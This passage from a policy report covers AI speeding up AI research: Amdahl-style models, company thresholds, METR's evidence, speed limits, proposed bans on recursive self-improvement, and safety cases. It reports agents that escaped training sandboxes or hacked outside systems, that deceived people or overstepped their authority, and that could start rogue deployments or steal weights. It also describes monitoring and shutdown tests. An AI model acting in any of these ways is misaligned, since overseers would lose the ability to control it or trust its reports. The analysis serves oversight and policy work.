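times as long as the one before. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is 1.2, each takes 11% less time than the last, so if the first takes six months, the eleventh takes less than two. If r is 0.7, the first three take about six, eight and eleven months. Progress then slows down even though AI is doing all the work.

Eth and Davidson conclude that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Using a later Forethought model, Davidson and Houlden estimated a chance of about 60% that full automation would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. These estimates depend on their judgements about quantities nobody has measured well.

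Critics of such models stress the limited supply of chips. An AI researcher with a promising idea still has to train models to test it, and a million AI researchers would have to share the same computers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple assumption in which labour and computing power matter equally, so that four times as much labour produces only twice as much research. Under that assumption, with computing power fixed, the factor in the Forethought example becomes

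2^(1/r − 1/2)

and progress speeds up only if r is greater than 2. With r at 1.2, each doubling would take 26% longer than the last.

Better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need, which weakens this objection. But some ideas can only be tested in very large models, and those experiments still need a lot of computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power. It could do so easily in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in another that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments. A legislator therefore can't rely on a shortage of chips to stop the loop, or assume that the loop will keep accelerating.

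### Why the last tasks matter most

A simpler formula shows what happens before AI does all the research. If AI does a share f of the work s times faster, and people do the rest at their usual speed, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. The table shows the results when AI works 20 times faster than people and when it works instantly.

| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up if AI is 20 times faster | Speed-up if AI is instant |
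|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 16.8 | 100 |
| 100% | 20 | No limit |

If AI does 90% of a 100-day project 20 times faster than humans would, its part takes 4.5 days and the human part takes ten. Automating another nine days of human work at the same speed cuts the total from 14.5 days to about six. Progress could therefore look modest for years and then jump as the last human tasks are automated.

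Those last tasks may well include checking results and approving the next training run, the steps where human control matters most. When people account for ten of the 14.5 days, a company in a race has a strong reason to shorten their reviews, and the commercial pressure to automate is greatest for these steps.

The formula treats research as a queue of tasks, though people and AI can work at the same time. It assumes a fixed mix of tasks, though researchers will do more of the tasks that AI speeds up. It also keeps s fixed, though a better model would work faster, and it ignores the quality of the work. Time spent on training runs belongs in the slow part of the formula, even when no person is involved. The formula gives the speed of research, which isn't the same as the speed at which AI improves.

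Cotra shows that researchers can speed up far more than AI progress does. AI improves through more computing power and better methods. If each had contributed half of past progress and computing power kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Since research also needs computing power for experiments, the labour behind it would have to speed up by the square of that, or about four to nine times. Allowing for ideas that get harder to find, Cotra's rough estimate is that researchers at a company whose progress has doubled must be working about ten times faster. Staff at Anthropic informally report about twelve times.

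### The thresholds companies have set

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for AI that does AI research in their frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic calls its threshold "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", according to Cotra's description of the July 2026 version of its policy. OpenAI's threshold is from its April 2025 framework, and Google DeepMind's is from its September 2025 framework.

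| Threshold | Wording | Response | Company's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, or the company expects it to be, and automated research plausibly explains this | Covers the danger in its public risk reports | Reached (10 November 2026) |
| OpenAI, High | As useful as giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Security controls during development and safeguards before release | Not reached by GPT-5 (August 2025) |
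| OpenAI, Critical | A "superhuman research-scientist agent", or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Safeguards during development, which must halt until OpenAI has specified them | Not reached by GPT-5 (August 2025) |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster, for example twice as fast as in 2020–2024 | Tighter security and a safety case | Not reached by Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) |
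| Google DeepMind, automation | Can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI, at a similar cost | Still tighter security and a safety case, including for large-scale internal use | Not reached by Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) |

Some of these thresholds describe what a model can do, and others describe how fast AI is improving. A developer can test a model's abilities before using it widely, but has to decide what counts as, say, a good mid-career assistant. The pace of progress is closer to what people fear, but takes months to measure. Anthropic partly avoids this delay by also counting progress it expects.

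The company used that option in November, after several months in which its figures were close to the threshold. In August, its public risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less certain, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but considered a factor above two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but said those models might already have crossed the threshold.

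On 2 November, before its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later, it said that it had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The report published the day before with Claude Mythos 5.2 said that that model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. But when the best estimate is so close to the threshold, the company has a lot of freedom to choose when to declare it crossed.

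### Evidence from inside the companies

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models rated the work, and they may share Claude's blind spots. It is also unclear how much this sped up research. If Claude did 26% of the work 20 times faster and had no effect on the rest, research would be only 1.3 times as fast. Cotra's tenfold speed-up would require AI to do about 95% of the work at that speed. Cotra's figure and Anthropic's can both be right only if Claude also greatly speeds up the work that people lead.

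Other evidence from Anthropic has similar problems. Anthropic has reported that its engineers each ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, but more code doesn't necessarily mean better research. An earlier risk report relied partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility of research speeding up substantially before AI automated all of it.

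A company could instead measure how often its agents complete real research tasks without human help. Such tasks would be more informative than most benchmarks, but researchers would choose which ones to delegate. The success rate would understate progress if they delegated harder tasks as the agents improved, and overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly. Success on short tasks would also be weak evidence that an agent could choose a research question worth months of work. Even so, an agent that completed half of the tasks that take a researcher a few hours would arguably be close to the assistant described in OpenAI's High threshold.

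The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the study, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

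METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively estimated that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

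The central figure is less certain than it looks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80% estimate. This matters because Anthropic's threshold depends on the cause of the acceleration as well as its size.

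METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted this analysis too. He also reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data suggests nearly full automation by the end of 2027. Such extrapolations assume that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones. The evidence shows that AI is speeding up AI research, but a regulator can't use it to determine whether Anthropic's threshold of two was crossed in July, in November or not at all.

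### Amodei's speed limit

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that AI progress had become drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. It said recursive self-improvement should be pursued "very carefully, if at all". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" as one of five principles for legislation.

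After training a significantly more capable frontier model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which Parekh says applies to any model that advances the frontier. During those two weeks, staff may use the model for safety and security work but not for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei calls Anthropic's measures experiments, not permanent commitments. The Straits Times sees the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of commercial pressure on the company, though Amodei says the wait may lengthen.

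A wait limits how many generations of AI can each help build the next in a given year. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. The rule therefore matters most if progress becomes extremely fast, which fits Amodei's description of it as "a control rod".

At today's pace, a waiting period would delay superintelligence by much less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might gain. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous AI system, which is only slightly weaker. The exact delays depend on a speculative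 model, but the reason they are short is convincing.

A short wait could still be useful if testers spent it looking for sabotage or hidden flaws before the model worked on its successor's code, and if someone had to act on what they found. An earlier proposal, Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, ties the limit to safety more directly. Each company would work out how fast it could safely advance with its current procedures and promise not to go faster, unless keeping that promise would leave it behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. The exception is understandable, but in a close race several companies could claim it at once.

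### Casar's proposed ban

Casar wants to ban recursive self-improvement (RSI) altogether. In early November, the day after METR's report appeared, Casar posted "Ban RSI". In an interview released on 11 November, Casar said that a "skinny bill" on this subject would be a priority in the next Congress and might even win Republican support. The bill would be much narrower than the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

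When asked how the ban would work, Casar referred to the Act, which, Reason reports, mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it. The closest thing to a definition is the first of the Act's six precursor characteristics, the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The Act would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with that capacity, even inside a company. Both reckless and intentional violations would carry criminal penalties.

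This wording would probably cover today's leading models, so a skinny bill that copied it would not be narrow. The sponsors have said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Lawyers could argue over whether doubling the pace of progress counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but "automate" has no such qualifier, and the text doesn't specify how much of the research a system must automate.

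A rival proposal from Representative Ro Khanna focuses more on what models do. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), the planned Human Control Over AI Act would outlaw models that recursively improve themselves, as well as models that independently alter their basic goals, the measures that contain them or the means of shutting them down. Both bans would last until the federal government had safeguards in place and an agency gave its approval. Changing a shutdown control without permission is a fairly clear act, but recursive self-improvement would still need a definition.

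### Can a rule separate self-improvement from ordinary engineering?

AI research is difficult to use as a trigger because it is hard to separate from ordinary programming. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* recounts how OpenAI's staff used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex, the company's coding model, to improve its training and support the deployment of later versions. This could be described as the model helping to build itself, or as programmers using a programming tool at work. A model that can fix a fault in a training run can use the same skills to fix one in a hospital's booking system.

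The Act's precursor clause can't separate these uses because it concerns what a system can do. A company couldn't keep such a model legal by promising to use it only for hospital software. Amodei's speed limit depends on use, so the hospital could have the model at once, while the developer's capability researchers would have to wait. The limit doesn't distinguish a dangerous loop from an engineer's request for help with a single bug. It forbids both during the wait if they serve the next model's capabilities, and allows both afterwards. That is crude, but a mistake would only leave an engineer with an older model for a few weeks, whereas a mistake under the Act could lead to prosecution.

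The scope of the speed limit is still disputed. Teaching a model to follow instructions better can make it both safer and more useful, so a developer could describe the same experiment as safety work or capability work. Resolving this would require people with access to the company's experiments, such as METR's staff at Anthropic, to check what each large experiment was for. A developer could also make many small improvements, none of them "significant", and never trigger a wait. A regulator could prevent this by adding up all the gains since the last wait.

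A ban may be better defined by what people do than by what the AI does. Anthropic described a limit of this kind to investors, according to 杨 (2026). *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, published by the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that the company has no plans to let Claude design and build frontier models without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that becomes technically possible. A law could require named employees to choose the main changes in each new frontier model, explain why they should work and approve the final training run. Engineers could still ask AI to fix bugs, but AI could not develop a frontier model with nobody involved.

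The difficult cases lie in between. An employee who approves hundreds of AI-written changes a day may understand very few of them, and if research becomes ten times faster, the same reviewers will face about ten times as many. Auditors could ask reviewers to explain a random sample of the changes they approved. The pace of progress is another check, and it doesn't depend on who wrote which code, but it is imprecise, as METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows. It is more useful for deciding when a company needs closer supervision than for proving that someone has broken the law.

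## What have AI companies committed to do?

Congress has passed neither Casar's ban nor Khanna's, so for now AI companies mostly set their own limits. Their most detailed promises are in their frontier safety frameworks. They have also signed joint declarations and made separate pledges about research and training.

Some of these promises have legal force because California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. But Anthropic and OpenAI deal with their legal duties in separate documents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a voluntary policy, and OpenAI (2026) says its main framework includes practices that go beyond the law. The companies' most ambitious promises may therefore be the hardest to enforce.

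### The highest level in each framework

The table shows how far five companies' frameworks go. None of the versions it covers has a level for superintelligence. Anthropic's row follows the July 2026 version of its policy, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December. OpenAI's row follows the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The other rows mainly follow the versions that METR compared in December 2025, and the companies may have revised those since.

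| Company | Highest level | Promised response | Who decides | Escape clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI that can replace its researchers or dramatically speeds up AI progress | Publish risk reports, log all important AI development and work on stronger security | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board | Will not follow its strictest recommendations alone |
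| OpenAI | "Critical": AI that creates a new kind of severe threat | Have safeguards in place during development, even if no release is planned | The chief executive, on the advice of an internal safety group | May relax its requirements if a rival releases a similar model |
| Google DeepMind | AI that can do the work of any Google team that improves AI | Tighten security and make a safety case | An internal governance body | Said in February 2025 that its measures might depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
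| Meta | "Critical": AI that "uniquely" enables a catastrophic attack | Stop development if it cannot reduce the risk | A leadership team | A danger counts only if the model "uniquely" enables it |
| xAI | No ladder of levels, only numerical limits on tests for malicious use and loss of control | Halt release, with no condition for halting development | The company | Lists limits and procedures that it "may utilize" |

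Meta has a division for superintelligence, but its framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules, has tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A superintelligent system might well reach the top tier for all four, but OpenAI would still have to assess it for each danger separately.

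Leading models are reaching the top of these scales. Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-run research. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had critical abilities in cybersecurity. An online critique of the 2025 framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had said this threshold sounded "extremely high", but OpenAI's models came close to it in 16 months.

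A level above OpenAI's Critical level is not strictly necessary. Critical has no ceiling, so the company would also need sufficient safeguards for a superintelligence, but it is hard to know what would be sufficient. The same critique found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" against misuse, even at the lower High level.

Anthropic used to promise that it would define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one, which would have produced new levels as they became necessary. It dropped this rule in March 2025, explaining that dangerous abilities do not naturally come in discrete groups. Its current policy has no numbered levels for future models and instead recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their systems are safe. Anthropic admits that companies may disagree about what makes an argument good enough, and would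 prefer outside bodies to judge.

### Exceptions for competitors

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision together. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models are already dangerous, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic must also commission an outside review when a risk report covers a model past the AI-research threshold and the company has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewers can publish their disagreements but can't block a release.

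The policy commits the company to a delay in only two situations, both of which involve models that have reached the AI-research threshold and depend on what competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead, and no rival will soon have such a model | To delay until it can strongly argue that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead |
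| Every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
| The race is close and at least one rival is careless | No delay |

The last row follows from the other two, though the policy doesn't state it. It may also be the most likely situation. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models were roughly level on the Epoch index in November, so neither had a clear lead. One careless competitor would also be enough to cancel the second promise. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but that doesn't oblige it to pause.

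OpenAI has a similar exception. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Meta's exception is in the definition of its threshold. If people can already get the same dangerous help from another company's model, Meta can argue that its own model does not "uniquely" enable the harm.

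Together, these exceptions could let one company's mistake lower the standards of several others. Suppose a careless developer releases a model that helps people design pathogens. OpenAI may then relax its requirements for a similar model, Meta may decide that its model no longer counts as critical, and Anthropic can no longer assume that all its rivals are careful. Each company could reasonably say that one more such model adds little danger, but the total danger would still grow because each new model gives attackers another set of safeguards to try to break.

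### OpenAI's statement of 30 November 2026

The frameworks set no limit on how capable a model can be, provided its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, instead proposes limits on capability itself.

The statement has two principles. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*). The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. OpenAI favours perplexity as the measure and would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor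 what models do.

Altman and Brockman think that even a perfectly aligned AI, with exactly the goals its developers intended, could be dangerous. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as writing that something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This is a stronger reason for a separate category than most companies give. A developer could pass every test for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and show that its system had no harmful goals, but still have built something too capable for people to control. This argument is hard to reconcile with the idea that limits should loosen as alignment improves. If alignment can't guarantee control, the limits should depend mainly on how well people understand and supervise the system.

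A limit "relative to people" also has to specify which tools those people may use, or it will rise with every new model that they can use. OpenAI could allow only tools that existed by a fixed date, as Genewein and colleagues did. Perplexity alone would not help, because there is no human score to compare with a model's.

Constantin points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it or what would happen if one did not. OpenAI's 2023 plan did assign enforcement to an international authority. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, asked for common measurements, shared procedures for reporting incidents and a way to make national and international standards fit together. The November statement adds the idea of a cap but gives nobody the power to impose it.

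Altman and Brockman made one promise that doesn't depend on what rivals do. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control, and called this a commitment that every frontier lab should be willing to make. But they gave no test for when control has been surrendered, so OpenAI could sincerely believe it was keeping the promise even if almost everyone else disagreed. OpenAI also plans to build an automated AI researcher, though it says it will look for ways to keep people involved as AI improves itself.

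Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a fair description of the first principle until somebody supplies a number. The second principle is more substantial because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. OpenAI had begun to apply this idea to training two months earlier, when its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI admitted it was still working towards safety cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

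Anthropic's reply focused on the measurement. Kaplan objected that a cap on perplexity could stop the wrong models. On the broader question, the two companies hold fairly similar views. Amodei wants to slow AI development down, but considers stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He also wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Both companies have named a condition under which they would stop, but neither has specified a test for whether that condition has been met.

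### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. They agreed that developers of frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits.

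The first layer is the company's own controls. Staff monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release, and make sure it doesn't hack into other systems. In the second layer, an internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any faults. In the third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again. In the fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

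The fourth layer addresses the risk that executives will ignore safety warnings. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. More monitoring would not have helped if executives ignored the results. A board committee that received the warnings directly could have overruled the executives, provided its members were willing to delay a valuable product.

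Despite its name, the accord treats superintelligence the same way as current models. It uses "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI, as does the executive order that Trump signed the same day. Its four layers apply to any frontier model, so a developer would need the same kinds of controls for a model slightly better than its last one as for a system far beyond human ability.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", which implies that governments still have something to do.

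### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common risk limits, and so no special limit for superintelligence.

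The alerts could still be useful. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reported in 2026 that models under test had reached systems outside their test environments, and a quick warning from one company might have helped the others check their own test environments. But Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign the Paris Call. The phrase "where appropriate" could also let a company decide that a model needs no outside test.

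### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power

In July 2023, two months after its proposal on governing superintelligence, OpenAI set up a team to work out within four years how to align a superintelligence. In *Introducing Superalignment*, it made an unusually concrete commitment to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem.

The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company and OpenAI broke up the team. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quoted Leike's public complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A Fortune article that month, citing about six people familiar with the matter, reported that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more.

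In their reply to Leike, quoted in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*, Altman and Brockman wrote that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI and that experience with real systems would help to show how to get there. That is a reasonable case for spreading safety work across a company instead of giving it to one team. Their reply did not mention the computing power or what happened to it.

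The wording would have made the promise hard to enforce anyway. It was unclear whether the team would get its 20% immediately or gradually over four years. The 20% was also a share of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, so if the company's total grew tenfold, that amount would be 2% of it. Nobody outside OpenAI could see how much the team was using. A better pledge would have promised a share of each year's computing power and let an auditor check it.

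### OpenAI's rule on releasing risky models

OpenAI has also loosened its rule on model releases. Fortune reported that the company previously would not release any model with more than "medium" risk. Under the 2025 framework, it can release a high-risk model once it has taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger.

The same revision removed manipulation from the dangers the framework covers. OpenAI said it would address manipulation through its terms of service, by restricting political uses and watching for violations. A year later, it included harmful manipulation in the separate document on its legal duties, which suggests that European rules led the company to cover it again.

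### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause training in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023. The original wording, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk at an acceptable level.

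Anthropic had made smaller changes to the policy before it dropped this promise. In October 2024, it admitted to several lapses in following the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, then extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush. In May 2025, it narrowed a security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who tries to steal a model. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model under that standard.

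Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026, explaining that two years of experience had shown its shortcomings as well as its benefits (Anthropic, 2026). The new policy describes a collective action problem, in which one company's caution does little good unless the others are cautious too. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it could no longer do safety research on the best models. It therefore separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also conceded that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

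Critics gave Anthropic some credit for candour. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but that saying so openly was more honest than silently breaking a promise. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund also preferred an honest policy to one the company would not have kept, though they worried that other developers might use the change as an excuse. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions of the policy that it might revise its commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. But many readers had taken the promise to pause as unconditional, and Anthropic had benefited from the trust this earned.

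Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop without ever having had to act on it. Nine months later, it announced that it had met the AI-research threshold in its new policy. The old policy had a similar threshold, and would have barred the company from training or deploying a model past it without adequate safeguards. The new policy calls for reports, reviews and security projects, but the company can continue while it works on them.

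Anthropic has a better record on promises to publish and to do research. It promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and wrote one for the next model, Opus 4.6. It also promised a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) appeared in August, six months after the first, and includes Claude's review of the company's assessment. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company aimed to develop, by January 2027, a method of attacking its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find flaws. It reported success in October. None of this work required Anthropic to give up a model or a month of training.

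### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused some training after the July attack on Hugging Face and the warning signs about Astra. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In mid-August, its largest planned run was still on hold while staff trained smaller models and looked for evidence that their safeguards worked.

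OpenAI also tightened its monitoring by requiring automated detectors to watch any training or testing in which its strongest models used tools. It aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not rule out a likely breach of an important security boundary within another 30 minutes. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it checked.

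This is the clearest case so far of a company acting on the top level of its framework. OpenAI had promised to have safeguards during the development of any model at the Critical level, and it treated Astra as if it might be at that level. It did not stop all work on Astra, but continued the training and tests that OpenAI itself judged to meet the new security standard. By October, the public was using GPT-6 Astra. The Critical level had led to a delay and better precautions, but it had not limited what OpenAI could build.

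In September, OpenAI paused again. Constantin reports that the company says it stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems. A second pause so soon suggests that August's precautions had not been enough. Around the same time, according to Basu, Altman said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

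OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and uses this to argue for shared rules that would stop cautious companies from falling behind. Yet by November its best model was roughly level with Anthropic's on the Epoch index. A company can apparently pause alone for a few weeks and remain among the leaders, which weakens the argument that such pauses are pointless. Staying among the leaders would be much harder after a pause of a year, which it might take to learn how to control a superintelligence.

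## What would a developer have to show before going past the threshold?

In August 2026, OpenAI decided for itself which of its paused training runs were safe enough to resume. A rule on superintelligence could instead require the developer to convince an outside authority first, with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally adopted them in 1965. Aircraft and car makers now use them too.

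*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope (the conditions under which the case holds). For a superintelligent system, one objective might be to keep the yearly chance of losing control below an agreed figure. The scope might cover only research in one data centre with no internet connection. The developer would then need a new case before selling access to the public.

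Developers of weaker models can argue that their models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Developers of more dangerous systems, according to the same paper, have to argue that their safeguards work or that the system will not use its abilities to do harm. A superintelligence would be too capable for the first argument, so its safety case would depend entirely on the other two.

### Five claims and how to test them

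A safety case for such a system would have to support at least five claims. Developers have not agreed on pass marks for any of them, so the last column gives examples of results that would defeat each claim.

| Claim | Test | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows what the system can do | Skilled testers try to draw out its full ability, with tools and plenty of computing power | A dangerous ability turns up later that the tests missed |
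| It does not tend to act against its developer | Staff tempt it to misbehave and search the records of its training and internal use | It deceives its overseers or gets round a safeguard |
| People can monitor it | Testers provoke or plant misbehaviour and count how much the monitors catch | The monitors miss more than an agreed share |
| Nobody can steal it, and it cannot copy itself elsewhere | Professional attackers try to extract its weights | They find a route that works |
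| People can stop it | Staff try to shut down every copy while a red team (testers who play the attacker) resists | A copy is still running at the deadline |

The strongest models of early 2026 would have failed the second test. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their authority to finish the task or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no flagrant attempts to gain long-term power. It relied mainly on real incidents and gave little weight to benchmarks of how models tend to behave.

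METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR thought they plausibly could start a small one but could not have kept it going if the company had seriously tried to shut it down. The agents were good at engineering but much weaker at stealth and strategy. METR expected rogue deployments to become considerably harder to stop within months.

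Theft may be the hardest problem for a company to solve alone. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report that found that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. The system could also steal its own weights from inside the company. Anthropic's 2025 decision to exclude sophisticated insiders from a security standard would be hard to defend for a superintelligence, which would be a more sophisticated insider than any employee.

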